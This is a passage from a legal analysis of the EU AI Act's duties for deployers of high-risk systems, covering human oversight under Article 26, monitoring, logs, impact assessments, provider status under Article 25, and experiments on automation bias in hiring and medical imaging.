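The amendment may still weaken oversight in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues see the literacy duty as reinforcing the competence requirement, and a softer duty reinforces it less. Employers may have fewer suitable people to appoint as overseers. The managers who set the overseers' workload may also know less about what the system gets wrong, and Article 26(2) does not require those managers to be competent in AI.

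### How much Article 26(2) demands

On the narrow reading, a deployer complies with Article 26(2) by naming qualified people. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act in roughly this way. They describe the deployer's obligations to implement oversight measures as "minimal", and criticise this because deployers are closest to the system's real-world use. The text gives this reading some support, because the operative verb in Article 26(2) is "assign", and Article 14, which requires effective oversight, addresses the design of the system. Laux and Ruschemeier, who favour a stricter reading, note that negotiators discussed moving a significant part of oversight to deployers, but that the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this.

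Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the necessary competence, training and support depend on Article 14. Since the legislature considered automation bias important enough to name there, they think deployers must also make overseers aware of it, to the extent that deployers control its causes. They call this interpretation possible and plausible. They also treat effectiveness as the legal standard, so a deployer could not just hand out a leaflet about automation bias without checking whether it worked.

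The stricter reading fits Article 26(2) better, because the narrow one makes the words "necessary support" almost redundant. If naming a qualified person were enough, a deployer could comply while giving her only a second for each case. Article 14 helps to identify her task, and therefore what she needs to perform it.

This does not make the deployer liable under Article 26(2) for every error an overseer misses, since competent people with enough time still make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that it would be hard to prove automation bias caused a particular decision, partly because people may disagree about what the correct decision was. They expect courts to rely mainly on experts who review the conditions in which the overseer worked. Article 26(2) regulates those same conditions. A deployer should be able to defend an isolated mistake if the conditions were good, but it will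 struggle to defend an arrangement in which no reasonable person could have caught the errors.

The Commission will have to address this question. Article 96(1)(a) requires it to issue guidelines on parts of the Act, and the July amendments added Article 26 to those parts. The amendments set no deadline for the Article 26 guidelines, though they set one of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on the overlap with product law. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Cypriot repost of a Commission text, lists guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers among the Commission's plans for 2026. In May, the Commission's draft on classification still described them as future work.

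No guidelines on Article 26 appear to have come out by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* concerns a separate duty that Article 27 places on certain deployers. So McClune's complaint that nobody explains how to provide or enforce qualified oversight is largely fair. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until late 2027 contracts, if anything, will determine whether human oversight is real. An employer that buys a hiring tool now could ask the vendor to state in the contract how long a proper review takes, and plan its staffing from that figure.

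### An invented example: 900 rejections in 15 hours

Suppose a retailer's hiring tool marks 900 applicants for rejection, and one recruiter has 15 hours to review the rejections before the letters go out. She has 60 seconds for each. If 5% of the rejections, or 45, are wrong and she catches a third of those errors at this speed, she saves 15 applicants and the retailer wrongly rejects the other 30.

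Suppose also that the recruiter is well qualified and that the retailer has otherwise organised her role properly:

| Requirement | What the retailer has done | Has it complied? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural person | A named recruiter reviews the applications herself | Yes |
| Competence | She has hired shop staff for ten years and understands the tool's scores | Probably |
| Training | She has taken a two-day course on this tool, with practice cases | Probably |
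| Authority | She can restore any applicant without a manager's consent | Yes, if she can also delay the letters |
| Support | She has 60 seconds per application and no second reader | No, unless the applications are very simple |

The retailer has failed to provide the necessary support. The recruiter's low detection rate is weak evidence that she lacks competence or training, because she might catch far more errors with five minutes per application. At that pace, the review would take 75 hours, or 15 hours each for five recruiters. If she cannot delay the letters when she runs out of time, the retailer has also given her too little authority.

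The 60-second limit is a problem even if the retailer assigned a qualified person and Article 26(3) lets it decide how many hours to pay for, because Article 26(2) also expressly requires support. This objection doesn't depend on Article 14's standard of effectiveness carrying over to deployers. A better defence would be that 60 seconds was enough for these particular applications. That might be true if the recruiter only had to check whether each applicant held a driving licence, but it is hardly credible if she had to assess a three-page CV.

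If the provider's instructions call for a careful review of a random 10% of rejections, the recruiter can spend ten minutes on each of the 90 applications in the same 15 hours. The retailer would then have a much stronger case that it had complied with Article 26(2) and (3). On average, the sample would contain only four or five of the 45 wrong rejections. Even if she caught all of them, about 40 people would still lose their chance of a job, more than under the rushed review of every application. The sample helps the others only if the retailer acts on the results, for example by holding back the remaining 810 letters once the recruiter has found several mistakes.

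## Following the instructions, monitoring the system and stopping it when necessary

A retailer that rereads only 10% of its tool's rejections can defend that choice if the provider's instructions for use call for it. Many of a deployer's other duties also depend on these instructions. Article 26, as the European Commission reproduces it, makes them the basis for using and monitoring the system. A deployer that uses a system for a purpose its provider never intended may have to take on the provider's obligations.

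These duties begin on the same dates as the duty to assign overseers. The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 26 but rewrote parts of Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, and Article 27, on impact assessments.

### Reading and applying the instructions

Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use a system in accordance with its instructions. Suppose the provider of the retailer's ranking tool states that it tested the tool on German and English CVs for shop work, and that nobody should use it to rank managers. As a technical measure, the retailer could block management vacancies in the software. As an organisational measure, it could make a named person responsible for reading each new version of the instructions and telling recruiters what has changed, because emailing the manual to the personnel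 department would do little to ensure that recruiters follow it.

A deployer should read the instructions before it signs the contract, because it must follow all of them. If they require a second recruiter every week and the retailer employs only one, it must find another or choose a different tool. Following the instructions also protects the retailer in a dispute. If it uses the system on Polish CVs and the instructions don't cover them, the provider can cite that use in response to any complaint about accuracy.

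### Informing staff and checking the register

Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before putting a high-risk system into service or using it at the workplace. The Act does not require their consent, although national law may give a works council further rights. If the retailer also uses its tool for promotions, it must tell shop assistants and their representatives before the launch. Outside applicants are not yet its workers, so they depend on a separate duty to inform people affected by decisions.

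Public authorities and EU bodies have their own registration duties under Article 26(8). If an authority finds that a system it plans to use is missing from the EU database, it must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. The European Commission's non-binding summary of the article describes a duty to ensure that the system is in the database. Because the ban applies "when" the authority finds that the system is missing, the article could be read as excusing an authority that never checks, but that reading would reward carelessness.

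Providers that rely on the exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks must also register in the database, so an entry does not prove that the provider treats the system as high-risk. The European Union's amending Regulation reduced the information these providers have to enter. A benefits office therefore needs to read the entry and check which kind of registration it is. Private deployers face no equivalent ban on using unregistered systems, but they should still ask why an entry is missing before they buy.

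### Assessing the impact on fundamental rights

Some deployers must assess how a system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, places this duty on public bodies and on private entities that provide public services, for their Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private entities may provide public services.

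The retailer does not have to carry out an assessment for its hiring tool, even if the tool affects thousands of applicants. A commercial bank must carry one out for its credit scoring but probably not for its hiring tool. The rule for providers of public services depends on the type of organisation, so, read literally, it covers a private hospital's tool for ranking nurses as well as its tools for patients.

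The assessment has six elements. A benefits office that plans to use a fraud-flagging tool might complete them as follows:

| Element | What the benefits office might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The tool examines each new claim before an official decides whether to investigate |
| The period and frequency of use | Every working day for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All claimants, especially self-employed people with irregular incomes |
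| The specific risks of harm to them | The tool wrongly flags self-employed people more often, and investigations delay their payments |
| How it will implement human oversight under the instructions | A trained official examines every flag and can release the payment |
| What it will do if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | A manager can switch to manual checks, and a separate team handles complaints |

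The deployer must do some of the work for the entry on risks itself. It must take the provider's information into account, but the provider may not know that the office serves a seaside town full of seasonal workers. Recital 96 encourages deployers to involve, where appropriate, representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. A claimants' association could tell the office how a two-week delay affects a family's ability to pay rent.

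A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or rely on one carried out by the provider. It must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed. After completing the assessment, it must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit a completed template. Under Article 27(3), it may be exempt from notification in the case covered by Article 46(1).

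Many of these deployers will also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and Article 26(9) requires them to use the provider's information for it where applicable. If that assessment already meets part of a deployer's fundamental rights duty, the amended Article 27(4) allows the deployer to refer to the relevant sections or copy them. The benefits office, for example, does not have to describe its complaint procedure twice, but it must still consider discrimination if its data protection assessment did not.

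The European Commission published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft consists of questions that follow the six elements, and an explanatory notice covers matters such as who must carry out an assessment and when. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and will be able to fill it in with an online tool.

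A good template will make the assessment easier to complete but will not by itself make it rigorous. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form. The wording of Article 27 largely supports this criticism, because it requires deployers to notify the authority but not to wait for approval, and leaves them to judge whether the information is still up to date.

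Member states might be able to demand more of deployers than the Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a journal article about public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum. It says national authorities may scrutinise fundamental rights more rigorously before deployment, but may not add to the Act's fully harmonised duties for providers. However, Article 26(10) expressly lets member states adopt stricter laws on police use of biometric identification, and Article 27 contains no such permission. A vendor or deployer opposing a national approval procedure would probably rely on that difference. The argument for stricter national rules is strongest for a state's own agencies, because a government can usually tell its benefits office to do more than the legal minimum.

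### Choosing the input data

Article 26(4) requires the deployer to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The retailer controls the job description it uploads, so it is responsible if recruiters leave in a driving licence requirement that the job no longer needs. If the vendor adds information from a professional networking site and the retailer cannot switch this off, the retailer does not control that part of the input.

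Representativeness matters for a set of CVs, though it makes little sense for a single one. Suppose the tool lets employers upload examples of successful staff, and the retailer chooses 50 store managers, 45 of them men. The tool may then favour applicants whose careers resemble those men's. Because the retailer chose the examples, it cannot blame the vendor entirely for that result.

To check for bias, a deployer may need sensitive information that it would normally avoid collecting. Article 4a(2), which the European Union added in July 2026, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, delete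 it after correcting the bias and record why they needed it.

The conditions also forbid the deployer from letting other parties access the data. The retailer could therefore compare selection rates by ethnic origin itself but could not send those records to the vendor for analysis. Article 4a(2) does not create a duty to look for bias. Sex and age are not special categories under the GDPR, so the retailer does not need this permission to compare men with women.

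### Monitoring and keeping logs

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation based on the instructions for use and, where relevant, to pass information to the provider. The provider needs this information for post-market monitoring, which tracks a product's performance after sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

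An overseer reviewing one application at a time may not notice a problem that is obvious across thousands. Suppose the instructions state that the tool selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. In the month after an update, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool shortlists 300 men and 200 women. The women's rate is only 67% of the men's, and with 2,000 applicants the gap is much too large to be due to chance. The applicants' experience or a badly written job description might still explain it. The retailer has to find out the cause, and it can do so only if somebody compares the figures regularly.

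The investigation will often depend on logs, the records the system generates automatically. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a benefits office whose claimants can appeal after a year. Data protection law may limit how long the office can keep personal data, so the office needs a reason for the period it chooses.

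Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", which leaves a gap when the vendor hosts the system. If the logs are on the vendor's servers and the retailer can see only the final rankings, the retailer may comply while holding almost no evidence of what happened. In a dispute, a contract that gives the retailer access to the logs, or regular copies of them, would be more useful than the statutory duty.

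Banks and other financial institutions have special rules because financial services law already regulates their internal governance. A bank satisfies the AI Act's monitoring duty by complying with those governance rules, and it keeps the logs with the records that financial services law requires. The monitoring concession appears not to cover the duties to report risks and serious incidents and to suspend a dangerous system, because Article 26(5) refers to "the monitoring obligation" and sets out those duties separately. A bank would be unwise to assume that its governance procedures replace them.

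### Informing the people affected

Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used on them. This duty covers the retailer's applicants even though a recruiter makes the final decision, because the system's ranking helps her make it. In law enforcement, the information rules of the EU's data protection directive for police and criminal justice apply instead.

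Article 26(11) does not specify when or how to inform people, or require the deployer to describe the system's reasoning. Article 86 provides a separate right to an explanation for some decisions. A sentence on the application page would notify candidates while they can still ask questions or mention a career break that the tool might misread. A sentence in the rejection letter might satisfy the wording of Article 26(11), but would help them much less.

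### A possible risk and a serious incident

Article 26(5) contains two emergency duties that are easy to confuse. One applies when the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk, as defined in Article 79(1), even when used as instructed. The other applies when the deployer has identified a serious incident, as defined in Article 3(49).

| | Possible risk | Serious incident |
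|---|---|---|
| What the deployer knows | It has reason to consider that use according to the instructions may result in a risk | It has identified an incident |
| Whom it must inform | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities |
| How quickly | Without undue delay | Immediately |
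| Whether it must suspend use | Yes | Not under the incident duty alone |

The retailer's figures on women illustrate the duty to act on a possible risk. Suppose its recruiters followed the instructions, the job description was sound, and the men and women had similar experience. Unlawful discrimination is very likely a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1), because the Act aims to protect fundamental rights. The retailer would then have to inform the provider and the authority and stop using the tool, even though nobody had yet proved that the update caused the gap. The words "reason to consider" and "may" mean that it cannot wait for the vendor to finish diagnosing the problem.

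The duty to stop using a system limits how much a deployer can gain by blaming the model. It applies when the deployer has used the system correctly and the system still appears dangerous. A deployer that keeps using it after that commits its own breach, however badly the vendor built the system.

If the recruiters had ignored the instructions, the suspension rule, read literally, would not apply, because it covers risks from use "in accordance with the instructions". Article 26(1) would still require the retailer to correct its use, and if it could not do so promptly, it could not lawfully keep using the tool. The retailer should also find out whether the tool would produce the same gap when recruiters follow the instructions.

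Suspension is realistic only if the deployer can work without the system. The retailer's recruiters can read CVs themselves for a few weeks, but if a benefits office has dismissed its case handlers, stopping the tool may also stop the payments. Article 26(5) has no exception for deployers without a fallback and does not state when use may resume. A sensible test would be whether the original concern has been resolved, for example because the provider has corrected the update and the deployer has checked the result on past cases.

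A deployer must report a serious incident faster and inform the provider first. This makes practical sense because the provider can warn other customers and correct the fault for everyone. It also gives the earliest notice to the company with the most to lose from an investigation, so the further duty to inform the authorities is important. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, for example because a start-up vendor has collapsed, it must still report the incident under Article 73, which governs providers' incident reports and applies to the deployer with the necessary changes.

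An incident often reveals a continuing risk, and the deployer must then suspend the system as well as report the incident. For example, if a hospital's triage software wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies, the hospital should report the death immediately. If staff had used the software as instructed, the hospital would also have reason to think that the next patient might be in danger, so it would have to suspend the software.

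Deployers may be unsure which authority to inform, because the July amendments gave the AI Office exclusive powers over some systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Recital 31 of the amending Regulation states that deployers outside the provider's corporate group remain under national supervision, so the retailer would normally report to its national authority. Law enforcement deployers do not have to disclose sensitive operational data.

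### Police searches of recorded footage

Article 26(10) adds rules for "post-remote" biometric identification, which searches recorded rather than live material for people's faces or other biometric features. When the police use it for a targeted search for a person suspected or convicted of a crime, they must request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They must make the request beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The European Commission's summary describes 48 hours as the limit for obtaining authorisation, but the article applies that limit to the request.

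The police do not need authorisation when they first identify a possible suspect if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. For example, the exception would probably cover detectives who take a robber's face from a shop's camera footage and run it through a database. If they then search a month of railway station footage for the man they have identified, they need authorisation. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search.

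Each use must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. The police may not use such a system in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of a crime or the search for a specific missing person. They must document each use in the police file, show the record to the supervisory authorities on request and submit annual reports, in each case without disclosing sensitive operational data.

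Law enforcement authorities may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output. If detectives arrested the man in the station footage only because the software matched his face, they would very probably breach this rule. An officer who compares the two images and agrees with the software has added a judgement but no new evidence, and Article 26(10) does not settle whether that is enough. A cautious police force would look for evidence from outside the system, such as a witness or a travel record. EU or national law can exempt the police from the separate requirement that two people verify each match, but the ban on relying solely on the output has no such exception.

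### Three ways to become a provider

A deployer can unintentionally take on the much heavier obligations of a provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists three situations in which a deployer or another third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system.

In the simplest situation, a retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk ranking tool already on the market by putting its own name or trademark on it. The parties may allocate the obligations differently by contract. The article mentions such contracts only for branding, so a deployer should not expect one to relieve it of provider status in the other two situations.

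A deployer also becomes a provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. Replacing the tool's language model would probably count. Retraining the tool on the retailer's own past hires is harder to classify, because it depends partly on whether the provider foresaw that change in its conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, stresses that AI systems change frequently and notes that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. A vendor's own update does not make the retailer a provider, because the rule concerns changes the deployer makes.

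The remaining situation is a change of purpose. If a deployer modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result, the deployer becomes its provider. Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose AI systems in this rule. (A separate provision makes product manufacturers the providers of certain AI safety components that they sell under their own names.)

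### An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose an employer subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot. A personnel manager uploads 200 CVs, asks it to score each one out of ten and invites the top 15 people to interview. The employer has not written any code or changed the model, and probably sees itself as a customer.

The employer's legal position depends on how the vendor has described the chatbot. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, recruitment is part of the chatbot's intended purpose if the vendor markets it for almost any task without consistently excluding high-risk uses. The vendor is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is the deployer. If the vendor has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the employer has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose and becomes a provider.

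The better view is that an employer who regularly uses a general-purpose system to rank applicants modifies its intended purpose under Article 25(1)(c), even if the employer only types requests. That provision applies to deployers of general-purpose systems and refers to modifying the intended purpose, whereas a separate rule covers substantial modification of the system. If Article 25(1)(c) covered only technical changes, an employer could avoid a provider's obligations by leaving the software as it was. It is less certain whether a single experiment by one manager would also be enough.

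As a provider, the employer would have to meet the requirements that a specialist vendor would otherwise meet for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It would also need a conformity assessment. It would keep its duties as a deployer because it uses the system itself.

Punzi and colleagues worked with Intesa Sanpaolo to study a similar recruitment system, which uses another company's general-purpose model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. The company that builds such a system is responsible for its compliance, even if it lacks technical information about the model. If compliance is difficult for a large bank, an employer with a chatbot subscription is unlikely to achieve it alone.

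### What the chatbot's vendor owes the employer

When a deployer becomes a provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. Under Article 25(2), it must nevertheless cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. The July 2026 amendments spelled out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's obligations;
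- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the employer, this could mean learning that the chatbot scores the same CVs differently when their order changes, and getting enough access to measure the effect. The amendments also allow authorities to impose fines for breaches of the duty. The vendor may still protect its trade secrets and intellectual property.

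The vendor owes none of this under Article 25(2) if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception removes most of the benefit in the chatbot case, because the clear exclusion of high-risk uses that makes the employer a provider will usually also release the vendor from helping it. If the vendor has excluded nothing, the employer might not be a new provider, and the vendor has to meet the high-risk requirements itself.

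The duty to cooperate matters most when a vendor neither intended a high-risk use nor ruled one out. Suppose a vendor sells a writing assistant solely for drafting letters, and its terms mention neither recruitment nor high-risk uses. An employer that uses it to score applicants changes the tool's purpose, and the vendor must help because it has not ruled out that change. But the vendor may have little documentation to hand over, because it did not have to prepare any for a letter-writing tool. Article 25(2) refers to "making available" documentation, which leaves room for argument about whether the vendor must write documentation that does not exist.

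An employer whose vendor refuses to cooperate might rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies an AI system, model or component for that system to specify the necessary information, access and assistance in a written agreement. The exception in Article 25(2) applies only to "this paragraph", so the employer could argue that the vendor must still make such an agreement. The vendor would reply that it never agreed to supply a recruitment system and that the employer is using the chatbot against its terms. The vendor's position seems stronger, because otherwise any customer could cancel the exception by breaking the contract.

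According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines. The chatbot's vendor may depend on another company's model and be unable to answer the employer's questions. Article 25(4) works best when the parties negotiate in advance, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for their agreements. Suppliers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, do not need an agreement.

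An employer that wants to use a general-purpose model for hiring should obtain the vendor's written permission and a promise of technical help before uploading any CVs. Without the vendor's technical information, the employer cannot complete the documentation required of it as a provider and will have to rank applicants without the model.

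## Whether human overseers catch a system's errors

A retailer that assigns a trained recruiter, follows the instructions for use and keeps every log still depends on the recruiter to notice when the tool is wrong. Experiments suggest she will miss many of its errors. In hiring studies, people who saw biased recommendations carried much of the bias into their own decisions. In a study of knee scans, AI help made doctors more accurate overall but less accurate on the scans the AI misread.

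An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output, which is the automation bias that Article 14(4)(b) mentions, or by rejecting a sound one, which researchers call algorithm aversion. None of the experiments below tested an overseer with the training, authority and support that Article 26(2) requires, supervising a real system over months. They mostly measured how people behave when an organisation simply shows them a system's output.

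### Hiring with biased advice

The most relevant experiment for EU deployers comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier taken an arithmetic test and played a lending game. The professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, or if the person they lent to had repaid more.

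One group of 460 professionals decided without AI. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade.

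The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, while the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce the nationality bias.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute this behavior to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and find that people overrode the AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. A deployer therefore cannot assume that staff who often override its system are correcting the system's bias.

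The European Commission (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for people who receive little more than a warning, but it cannot show how recruiters would perform with clear instructions to correct discrimination, full CVs and real jobs to fill. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the system. Deployers could provide that guidance through training under Article 26(2), for example by telling recruiters to disregard a low score that results from a career break.

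People followed the advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 online participants four minutes to choose three of five CVs for each of four jobs. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants chose first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the racial preferences the researchers had measured in real language models.

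For well-paid jobs such as construction manager, the results were as follows:

| Recommendations | How often participants chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

When the system's bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring made no detectable difference. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for these jobs when the system recommended only non-white candidates.

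Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, no single choice in this experiment was a mistake. A participant who picked two white men and one Black man had picked three suitable people. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of choices. A recruiter could therefore review each vacancy carefully and still miss the bias, so the retailer also depends on monitoring selection rates under Article 26(5).

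The candidates' equal qualifications also limit the finding, since following a recommendation does little harm when the candidates seem equally good. The experiment does not show that people would choose a clearly weaker candidate because an AI recommended him. Wilson and colleagues also discarded the 345 of 2,300 rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, which probably removed some of the least attentive reviewing. They call for more studies with experienced recruiters.

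In both experiments, biased advice produced more biased decisions. Adherence to the advice was much higher in the American experiment, but the two differ in too many ways to tell why. The European participants were professionals with money at stake and an explicit warning about discrimination, while the American participants had a strict time limit and little reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another.

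Noticing a system's bias may help people resist it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 participants made hiring decisions with an AI that favoured German or Turkish candidates. According to Wilson and colleagues, participants relied on the AI less when they noticed its bias. Employers could make bias easier to notice by showing recruiters the tool's selection rates for each group, where employers can lawfully collect the data.

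### Doctors reading scans

Medical studies can measure errors more directly, because a scan usually has a correct diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to check 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, in random order with a 14-day break between rounds.

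The clinicians made 290 errors in their 8,000 readings with AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. Wang and colleagues attribute these 132 errors to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites the percentage as an example of a failure that Article 14(4)(b) anticipates but cannot prevent.

On its own, the percentage makes the AI look more harmful than it was. It also corrected 833 of the clinicians' errors, more than six times as many as it caused. The study's breakdown of the readings gives these approximate accuracy rates:

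| | Share of readings | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| The AI was wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |
| All readings | 100% | 87% | 96% |

The second row is the best measure of oversight. When the AI was wrong, its advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy by about ten percentage points. Clinicians who had been right on their own still gave the correct answer about three times out of four. Some of the 132 changes were probably due to chance, because a doctor who reads a difficult scan twice may reach different conclusions even without AI.

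Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes, explained its confidence scores and told them not to rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low. Wrong advice still misled them most often in those low-confidence cases. The researchers later interviewed 20 of them, and all denied that the AI had misled them. An employer that asks its recruiters whether they are aware of automation bias may likewise get reassuring answers that are weak evidence of how the recruiters make decisions.

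Experience helped doctors avoid the AI's errors. The AI misled sports medicine experts 1.6 times per 200 scans, trainees 3.1 times and other orthopaedic doctors 4.5 times. The last group's accuracy also improved the most with the AI, from 79% to 95.5%. The study tested a single diagnosis in a laboratory setting, without patients, and two of its authors worked for an AI company.

Another experiment found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To establish the system's credibility, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced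 radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

A tool that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long, so these figures do not predict error rates in hospitals. They do suggest that a deployer should not judge an overseer by her first weeks with a system that happens to be performing well. In both studies, the less experienced readers were the most likely to accept the AI's mistakes, which is a reason not to give the checking to junior staff on the ground that the AI does the difficult part.

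### Losing skill through routine use

An overseer who is competent when the deployer assigns her may later become less so. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

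The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the decline. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the study was observational and cannot prove that using AI caused the change. Zhou points out that the patients may have differed in other ways, and that the study did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly.

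A Japanese-led study reached the opposite result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a journal editorial, reports that Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, and found no decline in their performance without AI. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved, while those who found few did not change. This study was also observational, covered only one centre, and had developers of the AI system on its team.

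Whether routine AI use erodes doctors' skill is unresolved and may depend on the doctor and the workplace. Patients may still be better off while the AI is running. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without it.

A loss of skill would do the most harm when a deployer has to suspend the system under Article 26(5) and its staff must work without it. A benefits office could prepare by having officials assess some claims each month without seeing the tool's flags. The office would learn whether they can still do the work, and could use their independent decisions to help check the tool.

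### The charge of false assurance

Before most of these experiments, Green (2022) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green also argued that the policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) develops this criticism. (This Wilson is not the author of the hiring experiment.) The term, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to descriptions of a "human in the loop" that make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. The paper advises readers to ask how the person affects decisions and whether anyone has evidence of that effect.

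*Humanwashing* relies partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people alone outperformed the AI and hurt when the AI alone outperformed people. The losses were in decision tasks, which include most of the uses listed in Annex III.

That comparison sets a high standard, because a recruiter with an AI tool may make better decisions than she would alone and still do worse than the tool alone. The knee study is an exception to the average. The clinicians were right 87% of the time and the AI about 91%, but together they reached 96%. The clinicians and the AI evidently made different mistakes, and the clinicians could recognise many of the AI's.

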